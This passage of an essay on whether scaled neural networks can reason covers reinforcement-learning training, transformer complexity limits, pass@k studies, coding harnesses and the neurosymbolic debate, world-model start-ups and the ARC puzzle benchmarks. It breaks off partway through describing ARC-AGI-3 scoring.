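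This essay supports believers in large language models less than they suppose, though they often cite it. Sutton recommends two methods, learning and search. The chess machine that won in 1997 searched by explicit rules, so its victory showed the value of computing power rather than the superiority of neural networks over symbols. Sutton also wants machines to discover things for themselves rather than contain what people have discovered, but a language model starts by absorbing what people have written. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel paraphrases Sutton as objecting to language models on the grounds that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and special training to use Excel.

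Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defended scale in that interview. In 2017 he had written an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which held that clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, how long training lasts, and an objective that keeps producing gains as training grows. His list also included two technical conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. In February 2026 he still believed this and had seen very little that contradicted it.

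Amodei's list includes more than spending. A developer who stops training a model to predict text and starts training it to solve problems has changed the objective, and a sceptic could call that a new method. Amodei counts both as objectives that scale, which makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less informative about which objective the next advance will need.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, is less confident in scale. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow. He thought making models 100 times larger would help but would not transform what they can do.

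### How developers train a reasoning model

Training begins with predicting the next word. The developer gives the network a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. A table of common phrases would be enough to predict "chips" after "fish and". But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, far too many to list, and most passages contain some that the table would lack. The network therefore has to find regularities that carry over to new text.

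Hinton told Mounk that predicting the next word forces a network to understand. If a passage ends with a question, he argued, the next word begins the answer, and nobody can predict it well without understanding the question. The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but real models still make errors, and these might be concentrated where understanding is needed, as GPT-3's answers about the moon suggest.

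Amodei gives a more concrete example from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model could estimate the price of another house by continuing the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data. It did this poorly, but it had not been trained on that exact task. GPT-2's predecessor was trained on fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Amodei says generalisation appeared only when the training text covered much of the web.

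The next ingredient is the chain of thought. In 2022 researchers found that language models answered simple logic and mathematics problems better if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked the model to think step by step. To multiply 47 by 36, for instance, a model can write that 47 times 30 is 1,410 and 47 times 6 is 282, and then only has to add the two results. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to do this without prompting.

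That training relies on reinforcement learning. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable and the text of failed ones less so. Nobody has to write out a solution. Hinton points out that this conveys much less information than showing the right answer, since the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. If it never succeeds, it gets no reward and learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

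Hinton compares the change to one in Go. Early Go networks copied expert moves and could not get much better than the experts. Later ones played against themselves, looked ahead to see where each move led and used the results to correct their intuitions, so they never ran out of data. Mathematics permits something similar, because a system can make a conjecture and try to prove it. Hinton expects the method to extend further, with a model drawing conclusions from its own beliefs and revising them when they conflict. But a contradiction shows only that some belief is wrong, not which one, so it would provide weaker feedback than the rules of Go do.

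Amodei says that reinforcement learning now improves models as predictably as next-word training did. On mathematics contests, each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to a model's score. Anthropic sees the same pattern on many other tasks. This supports the view that money helps, but each further gain costs about ten times as much as the last.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further, maintaining in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that such a model reasons "like a human would". His main evidence is a May 2026 proof in which a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in a single attempt. He told readers to look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary of it. Bubeck also dismissed an influential critique by Apple researchers,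 who found that the models they tested failed on surprisingly simple puzzles, saying it reflected a training quirk that newer models do not share.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in AI planning at Arizona State University, explains the same successes differently. According to Quanta Magazine, he thinks these models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, called "approximate retrieval", that is closer to pattern matching. Developers can check whether code runs and whether a proof is correct, so they can keep rewarding sequences of steps that happen to lead to good results. In his account, the model can assemble a plausible answer by imitating such steps, without learning a general procedure. Determining whether the written steps even cause the answer requires experiments on the models themselves. Bubeck and Kambhampati agree about the training method and the proofs, so another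 impressive proof would not settle their disagreement.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Theorists can at least say what a network could compute if training went perfectly. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer updates every position in the text at the same time. This makes it fast to train, but it also means the number of sequential steps is the same for a short problem as for a long one.

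In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, as a result, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it answers in one pass and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. These are the problems that a circuit of threshold units can solve with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of units that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class includes multiplication and sorting, but probably not keeping track of five cups as they are shuffled.

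Suppose cups A to E stand in a row and someone swaps two positions at a time.

| Step | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | E B D A C |

A model that writes out the row after every swap needs only the previous row and the next swap to write each new one. A thousand swaps take a thousand rows, but the last row is no harder to write than the first.

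A model that has to give the final order immediately must combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could merge them in pairs, since two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and only 20 for a million. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list will always need more rounds than the model can carry out.

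In the 1980s, David Barrington showed that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which covers what circuits of simple logic gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists assume, no shortcut lets a fixed number of layers handle every list. This argument works only for five or more cups, and a shallow method exists for four.

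Merrill and Sabharwal then proved that a transformer can track the cups if the number of steps it writes can grow in proportion to the input's length. If that number can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way. The LessWrong commenter who expected networks to get much further with a loop was therefore right about what they can compute.

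These theorems weaken the objection that Veres took from Fodor and Pylyshyn. For any efficient procedure on symbols, some setting of the weights lets a transformer carry it out, provided the transformer can write down its intermediate results. But the theorems do not provide a way to find that setting, and training may produce a different one. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. A network with dozens of layers has enough depth, in principle, to merge more swaps than anyone would type, so if it gets 20 swaps wrong, the cause is more likely what it learned than a lack of depth. Longer chains are also riskier in practice, because one wrong row spoils all the rows after it.

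### Did the proofs of 2026 change the assumption?

The result about cups depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, which nobody had proved when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. In late 2026 AI companies announced answers to several related questions, so the assumption needs checking.

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, and AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that computer scientists are organising an independent review. The hypothesis holds that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. Even if the review confirms the disproof, the result concerns how long very hard searches take. Tracking cups is an easy problem, and the only issue there is how many steps can happen at once.

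On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP differs from VNP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result concerns which polynomials a computer can evaluate efficiently with arithmetic operations, and that it does not separate P from NP. A day later, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was most surprised that an AI had proved any lower bound above 2, which he had expected to be almost as hard as resolving P versus NP.

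OpenAI did not announce the closest result. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* (2026) reports that two researchers found it in the paper on matrices. If the proof is right, which independent specialists have yet to confirm, any circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs slightly more than a fixed number of gates per item. This bounds the number of gates, but TC⁰ and NC¹ differ in depth, and both allow far more gates than this. A shallow circuit can find duplicates by comparing every pair at once, so the problem cannot separate the two classes.

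The assumption therefore seems to have still been unproved in early December 2026, and none of these results refutes it. If somebody refuted it, the cups example would no longer show an advantage for writing. The broader advantage would remain as long as some problem in P lies outside TC⁰, which is a weaker assumption.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers usually report how often a model is right on its first attempt. Researchers who want to know what a model can do at all use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

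pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that is right 2% of the time will succeed at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of about 99.4%.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the original models solved more when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but adds no new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, however, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

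The ranking can reverse, for example, if the original model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, the new model might solve one of them 90% of the time and never solve the other.

| | Average score with 1 attempt | Average score with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 99.4% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Almost any user would prefer the second model, although it can no longer solve one of the problems. Training led it to rely on a method that earned rewards and to stop using others, including one that sometimes worked.

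Other researchers objected to the measure. The answer to some contest problems is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. A high score after many attempts can come partly from luck. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead for any number of attempts.

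Others objected to the amount of training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It then solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains depended on how long training lasted and how well the original model had done on the task. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test, using invented operations on strings of letters. A model first learned the operations separately. After reinforcement learning on combinations of two, it could handle longer combinations that were not in its training. Next-word training on the same data did not produce this ability. This result is stronger evidence that training can produce rules than a high contest score is, because the researchers knew what the model had seen.

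The results are compatible. Short training on familiar problems may mostly sharpen what a model can already do, while longer training on suitable combinations adds something new. The two effects remain hard to tell apart, even after work from 2026. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 300 papers and concludes that reasoning in language models is "a family of scaffolded behaviors", shaped by scale, training signals, tools and the way researchers test. An improvement on one benchmark may come from a better checker or prompt rather than from more general reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine, findings about small open models may not apply to the leading commercial ones, whose workings are trade secrets.

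Even Yue and colleagues' conclusion poses a problem for cveres's view. If reinforcement learning only brings out methods that the original model already had, the model learned them by predicting text, which is the imitation that cveres thought could not produce reasoning. To defend that view, a sceptic has to argue that the original model's rare successes came from luck or retrieval, and pass@k can't establish that.

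The distinction between ability and reliability also matters less on long tasks, where errors at individual steps compound, as they did for Codex. A model that gets each step of a 50-step proof right 80% of the time will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. Nobody would read through that many attempts to find the proof, so for a funder, a more reliable model that usually completes it can do something new, even if the first model arguably had the ability already.

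### Work that no program can check

The method needs a way to check results, and many tasks that people care about don't have one. Amodei gives 90% odds that within ten years AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". He attributes about half of the remaining doubt to wars and other disruptions. The rest concerns work whose quality is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery or writing a novel. For coding, where tests exist, he expected AI to do the whole job within one or two years.

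Patel objected that the emphasis on checking suggests doubt that the models generalise, since people become good both at work that can be checked and at work that cannot. Amodei replied that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from the first kind to the second, but gave no figures. If that generalisation is weak, cveres's prediction about planning could still hold.

Patel also asked why companies build separate training exercises for office programs such as Slack if models will soon learn on the job. Amodei answered that the exercises serve the same purpose as the variety of web text did for GPT-2. They are meant to be broad enough that the model can handle programs it has never practised on. If he is right, each new program should need less special training than the last. But if developers still have to build new exercises for every kind of work, the models are learning skills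 one at a time, and spending more will add skills without removing the need for new exercises.

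## The view that funded laboratories will find other methods

Noah's reply does not depend on whether scale produces reasoning. A company that wants a machine to run a warehouse or find a new drug does not care whether the machine uses a neural network, a set of rules or a mixture. If one technique stops improving, the company has a strong reason to pay for another. Even a proof that the networks of 2022 could never reason would therefore provide little evidence about what their owners would build next.

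Money also pays for many attempts at once. Suppose ten groups try different ideas and each has a 5% chance of getting past the limit. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 40%. cveres could answer that 5% is far too high when nobody knows which direction is right. At 0.5% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 5%. The chances also aren't fully independent, since groups that share a mistaken assumption will fail together.

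cveres and Noah can both be right about techniques, one about today's and the other about their successors, but their forecasts conflict. cveres expected AI as a whole to stay at pattern recognition for the foreseeable future, whatever anyone spent, and a successor that worked within that time would refute this.

Noah took less of a risk, because a successful new method would prove the reply right, while a failed one would only mean that the search continues. The changes funded organisations have made since 2022 are therefore more informative than the reply. They have combined language models with ordinary software and begun to fund networks that learn in other ways.

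### Ordinary software around the model

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a language model inside a harness. When a user asks it to fix a failing test, for example, the harness sends the model the request and some background, and the model replies with a structured instruction, such as "run the test". If the user's permission rules allow it, the harness runs the test and returns the output. The model's next instruction may be to read a file or change a line, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, describe Claude Code's core as "a simple while-loop".

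Proof checkers can work in the same kind of loop. A model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether each line follows from earlier ones. The checker cannot suggest what to try next, but it rejects invalid steps on any subject, which GPT-3 failed to do in the green cheese example.

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's harness, more than 500,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, takes the leak as proof that Claude Code is a hybrid system. He points to a 3,167-line file that he calls its kernel. Much of it is one big "if this, then that" statement with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, which Marcus thinks the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised at once. He credits Claude Code's quality to this mixture rather than to scale.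 He also counts as hybrids AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the theorem provers AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. He argues that Anthropic did what he had recommended for 25 years and has not publicly acknowledged it.

Claude Code combines a network with rules, as does any chatbot with a login page, but cveres's argument depends on which part does the reasoning. Counting branches cannot settle that, because all large programs have many branches. Liu and colleagues, who locate the main loop in a different file from the one Marcus chose, conclude that the model decides what to do and the harness carries it out. They cite an estimate that only 1.6% of the code is decision logic for the AI, while the other 98.4% handles matters such as permissions, memory and recovery from errors. This estimate needs careful interpretation because the code does not include the model's learned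 weights.

The usual reply to Marcus is that calling a program is an old and minor addition, and that the model does the hard part. One reader of his essay recalled that OpenAI already screened GPT-3's output for forbidden content by matching strings of text. This reader sided with Marcus and saw such filters as an admission of defeat. The filters are also evidence that rules around a model are not new, so such rules alone can't explain why coding assistants became so much better.

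In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues studied the source code of eleven harnesses and wrote that "the model supplies the intelligence". The smallest harness has about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, a command line. On a standard test of repairing real software, it scores in the same range as harnesses a thousand times larger. The scores come from different models at different dates, so they do not isolate the harness's contribution, but they suggest that a strong model can repair software with very little symbolic help.

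Other evidence favours Marcus. Barbaste and colleagues report that another group started with a similarly bare harness, had software improve it automatically and reached 71.9% on the same test. The gain came from better tools, longer memory and extra software between the model and its tools. Improving the written instructions alone did not produce it. To search code, the programmers of all eleven harnesses preferred exact text search and similar rule-based tools. None of the harnesses searches code by comparing learned lists of numbers, as a network does with "Tuesday" and "Thursday". Infobae reports that in August 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. In OpenAI's test, training alone achieved this 93% of the time, and the figure reached 100% only after programmers added a rule that made other formats impossible.

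The rules in a modern harness contain almost nothing about the subject of the work, whereas programmers in the 1980s wrote specialists' knowledge, such as a doctor's, into the rules of classical symbolic AI. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that the team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. By his account, most of what remains, apart from the display, deals with security, permissions and automatic checks. If the rules did the reasoning, better models would not make so many of them unnecessary. Harnesses still make a large difference to some results, including scores on unfamiliar puzzles, but models have also improved greatly on those puzzles with an unchanged, minimal harness.

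Marcus's accusation of secrecy is weaker than his technical point. He told an interviewer in November 2026 that every company now builds hybrids and none wants to admit it, partly out of pride and partly because it is easier to raise money with a simple story. Infobae replied that OpenAI had published an article on harness design in February, that Anthropic had published several, and that Amazon and Google DeepMind openly use the word "neurosymbolic". But the word "symbolic" never appears in the OpenAI and Anthropic texts that Infobae's columnist read, and those companies call the work software engineering.

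The outcome of this dispute matters surprisingly little to the 2022 exchange. If the network does the hard part of programming, cveres was wrong about what networks can do. If the rules do it, cveres's prediction about networks without symbols still stands, but well-funded people have added the symbols, as Noah expected. cveres can still argue that a network with classical rules won't amount to AGI either. Marcus would partly agree, since he calls today's additions patches and says the field has to start over.

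### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

It is hard to measure what rules contribute to a coding assistant because so many parts change at once. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, made at Tufts University with a simulated robot arm and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a tower from one place to another, one block at a time, and may never put a larger block on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n blocks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three blocks need 7 and four need 15.

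One system was a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written command directly into movements. It was trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. The other was a hybrid with no complete games in its training data. Its logic program inferred what each action requires and changes from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking that people had labelled. A classical planner then searched for a sequence of actions that solved the puzzle, and small networks carried out the movements. Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of the vision-language-action model that received a correct plan, one command at a time.

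| Task | Network alone | Network given correct plans | Hybrid system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks, absent from training | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The hybrid also trained in 34 minutes, against about 40 hours for the network, and used about an eightieth of the energy.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus presents the results as evidence that networks fail to generalise and that hybrids do far better. The three-block result has a simpler explanation, which is that errors in individual moves add up. The network completed a single move 87% of the time, so even with a perfect plan it would complete seven in a row only about 38% of the time, close to the 34% observed. This check is rough, because many games failed early and most of those that got past the fourth of 14 steps finished. But Duggan and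 colleagues also attribute the failures mainly to imprecise movements, not to moves in the wrong order. Bad planning also cannot explain why the network that received correct plans did worst of all.

The network failed all 50 four-block games, although at 87% success per move it should have completed the fifteen moves about 12% of the time. It seemed to replay the three-block game, where the first block goes to the right-hand platform, but with four blocks that block belongs in the middle. The version with correct instructions made the same mistake, completing the step only when it happened to drop the block while passing over the middle. This is pattern recognition in the sense cveres meant, since the robot repeated a familiar movement where the rule required another.

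It doesn't follow that networks in general cannot plan this game. Duggan and colleagues also explained the rules to GPT-5, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2025, and showed it pictures of the start and the goal. It wrote out the shortest solution in 84% of 50 attempts and gave an invalid plan in the rest. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. Duggan and colleagues concluded that such models are unreliable planners, which was fair at the time. But for cveres's argument, GPT-5's 84% success rate without special training in the task is at least as significant as its 16% failure rate.

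Later experiments found similar advantages for hybrids elsewhere. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a network extracted the relevant facts from images and a planner did the rest. This hybrid solved 90.3% to 99.5% of simulated household tasks. On a real robot arm, the hybrid in *NS-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 60% of 100 trials, compared with 40% for an ordinary network. *SkipVLA* (2026) replaced some of a network's steps with classical planning on real pick-and-place tasks. This raised the success rate and cut energy use by 29% with one network and 52% with another.

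Unlike much human work, all these tasks can be described completely as a list of objects, the states they can be in and the actions that change them. Marcus concedes that the Tufts system is purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each occasion requires. The study also provides little evidence about what heavy investment can achieve, because Duggan and colleagues did all their training on a single graphics card.

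### Predicting something other than words

LeCun wants to change what the network learns to predict. Predicting the next word is feasible because the vocabulary is limited, but video is much harder to predict. A camera in a moving car records trees whose leaves flutter in the wind, and nobody could predict how every leaf will move. A network that has to predict each pixel will use much of its capacity on unpredictable, useless details.

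LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, avoids this by never predicting the picture itself. One network turns the part of the video the system has seen into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for the part that comes next. A second network tries to predict the later list from the earlier one, and training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the actual one. The lists can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the car ahead. But training could succeed without the system learning anything useful, because every prediction would be perfect if every scene produced the same list. Designers must therefore add a condition that keeps the lists varied.

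A system that makes good predictions of this kind can plan by comparing where different actions would lead. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that LeCun's group at Meta built a version called V-JEPA 2, and that a robot running it moved specific objects on command, though it had not seen them before.

JEPA still uses deep learning from examples and has no built-in symbols, so cveres would have little reason to expect more from it than from language models. For Noah, it is the sort of alternative that funders were supposed to look for.

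LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop it. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, as Business Day's *AI start-up of former Meta bigwig bags $1bn in funding* (2026) reports. It had only 12 employees at the time, according to DT Next's *Meta's former AI chief's startup valued at $3.5 bn*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that it had no product or research result of its own. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, had warned that it would begin with fundamental research. In September, Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* quoted the co-founder Michael Rabbat as saying that AMI was still doing research and planned no announcements about products or dates.

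LeCun and academic colleagues have published more than the company has. In May 2026 he, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero proved under what conditions a version called LeJEPA recovers the true quantities behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), the hidden quantities must follow a bell curve, and the training data must cover the possible situations roughly evenly. The three researchers tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. The network recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, when the arm had explored evenly, but R² never rose above 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing goals.

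That second figure could be a problem for AMI's business. The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that AMI wants to work with manufacturers, biomedical firms and others with a lot of data. But factories mostly record people and machines pursuing goals, so their data may resemble the bad case more than the good one.

Two later results are more encouraging. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), LeCun and Balestriero reported in October that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. In November, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) described a model, also co-developed by LeCun, that adjusts while planning when, for instance, an object weighs less than expected. Both results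 concern the quality of a model's predictions, and neither gives AMI a machine that does useful work its competitors can't do.

### Other bets on a successor

David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left to found Ineffable Intelligence. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided "an amazing shortcut". His systems are supposed to learn instead by trial and error in simulated worlds, an established method called reinforcement learning. Most laboratories apply it to models already trained on human text, but Silver wants to do without the text. His past successes came in games, where the score shows whether a strategy worked. He also hopes to cover science and government, where Ineffable has to find a comparable measure of success.

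Sutton is also looking for other methods. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. His new company, Oak Lab, wants to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes two other companies that want to build networks that need far less data. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people learn with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models. It may abandon gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights behind nearly all deep learning. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to cut the data needed a hundredfold and develop models that learn continuously.

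Accelerated Understanding has gone further in replacing current designs. According to Business Standard's *AI founders who walked away from Bezos' Prometheus to model the universe*, the founders, Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik, dropped the transformer in favour of neural operators, networks that learn how physical quantities change across space and time. In tests, their model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about 5 million times what leading language models usually accept. This is impressive engineering for problems such as weather or the heat in a chip, but the amount of data a model can take in does not show whether it reasons about that data.

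TypeSafe AI made a smaller change and has had the quickest commercial success. Its model, Jev, is still a transformer, but instead of text it outputs probabilities for other software to use (UA.News, *TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at $7.5 bln valuation*). The company says a third of the Fortune 500 already use it. Jev supports Noah's premise that customers pay for results and don't insist on one kind of model, but it is not an attempt to get past pattern recognition.

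| Company | What it changes | Money | Result or stage in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Predicts embeddings, not words or pixels | $1.03 billion | Research, no product plans announced | Business Day, Cadena 3 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learns by trial and error, without human data | $1.1 billion | Planning "superlearners" | City AM |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learns from far less data | $180 million | Research | The Decoder |
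| Core Automation | Learns continuously, from less data | Sought $500 million to $1 billion | Raising money early in the year | The Decoder |
| Accelerated Understanding | Uses neural operators for physics | Sum not reported | 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt | Business Standard |
| TypeSafe AI | Outputs probabilities, not text | $870 million | Jev, in commercial use | UA.News |

World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, builds models of three-dimensional space. It raised $1 billion in February 2026, according to ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026), and has a product called Marble that creates scenes for users to explore. In AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Li distinguishes such models from language models because they learn the regularities of space and time,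 including how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force.

Investors have behaved much as Noah predicted. Steve Jang, whose venture capital firm backs a start-up called Overworld and other makers of world models, told Fortune (2026) that the future is "many different types of models with many different philosophies and architectures". Sutskever's claim that AI is returning to an "age of research" also fits the prediction, especially since he added "just with big computers". He argues that ideas are scarce again, but that testing them still takes a lot of money.

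The established laboratories fit Noah's description less well. Tworek, who had helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left because fundamental research was no longer a priority there. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he calls such research impossible at such a commercial company. Meta reorganised its AI work around language models in June 2025, a few months before LeCun left. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since it announced plans for large world models early that year. A departing founder has reasons to describe a former employer as closed to new ideas, but two such departures suggest that "savvy" organisations can neglect alternatives while their main product is selling well. Noah's reply still holds, because outside investors then funded the people who left.

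People who believe in scaling can accept all of this and still doubt that the alternatives are necessary. Transformer reports that scaling continues to work and that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop. Language models might reach AGI, however people define it, before any of these companies has a working alternative.

### What a successful alternative would look like

A large funding round is evidence of what investors expect, and some of these companies raised money before they had anything to show. Their founders' promises suggest better tests of their methods. LeBrun says robots built with current technology would not be useful in homes or on streets. AMI would have a strong case if its robot could work in unfamiliar homes and a robot run by a language model at similar cost could not. Tworek's promise is even easier to check. A model that matched the leading ones after training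 on a hundredth of their data would be hard to dismiss. Ineffable's system would need to make a discovery outside games that it had not learned from people.

The comparison has to separate the effect of the new idea from everything else that changed. In the Tufts study, the hybrid was better at moving blocks as well as at choosing moves, so planning accounts for only part of its advantage in the headline figures. In a convincing experiment, researchers would give both systems the same task, computing budget and tools, then remove the new component and see whether the advantage disappeared.

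A success would also support different people depending on the method. If JEPA worked, Noah would be right that funders find other ideas, but so would those who think networks can learn to reason without built-in symbols. Only a system that succeeded because somebody had given it explicit symbols would support cveres's diagnosis, and none of the ventures in the table describes its method that way.

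The verdict depends on timing, because competitors copy what works. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same harnesses three months apart and found that OpenAI's had adopted part of Anthropic's vocabulary word for word. If a start-up's method succeeded, the large laboratories would probably add it to their own models, and people would soon count it among current techniques. A fair test of Noah's reply therefore needs a list of techniques that were current in October 2022, the date of the exchange with cveres.

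## Can AI solve unfamiliar puzzles? The ARC tests

According to cveres, networks do badly where they have no examples to learn from. This is hard to test, because a company can train a model on almost any task it knows about in advance, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model would do on other tasks. In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to avoid this problem. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. AI systems did badly on each version at first, but the best now come close to a perfect score on all three.

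### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A chess program may play well because programmers gave it their knowledge of chess, or because it played more practice games than a person could in a lifetime. With enough knowledge or practice, developers can bring a program to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so Chollet considers skill alone poor evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and new experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the newest test, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

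Memorised patterns should be of little use in these tests, because every puzzle has its own rule, the solver sees only a few examples of it, and the foundation keeps the puzzles for official scoring private. The rules draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, which nearly everybody has. It includes knowing that objects persist, things fall, and one shape can be inside another.

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. In this small invented example, digits stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

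```
Before      After
. 4 .       . . .
. . 7       . . .
. . .       . 4 7
```

In one puzzle, the coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. The solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after" version.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. For example, cells might fall towards whichever side has a grey border, then take on the colour of the first object they touch. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

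ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* describes one in which the player carries a symbol across a map to another object and has to transform the symbol on the way so that the two match. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a few keys, and must discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

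The designers tried to make the games differ from one another and from existing video games. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also had a program press random keys up to a million times to make sure that luck could not get a player past any level after the first.

### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

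The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a person playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1.

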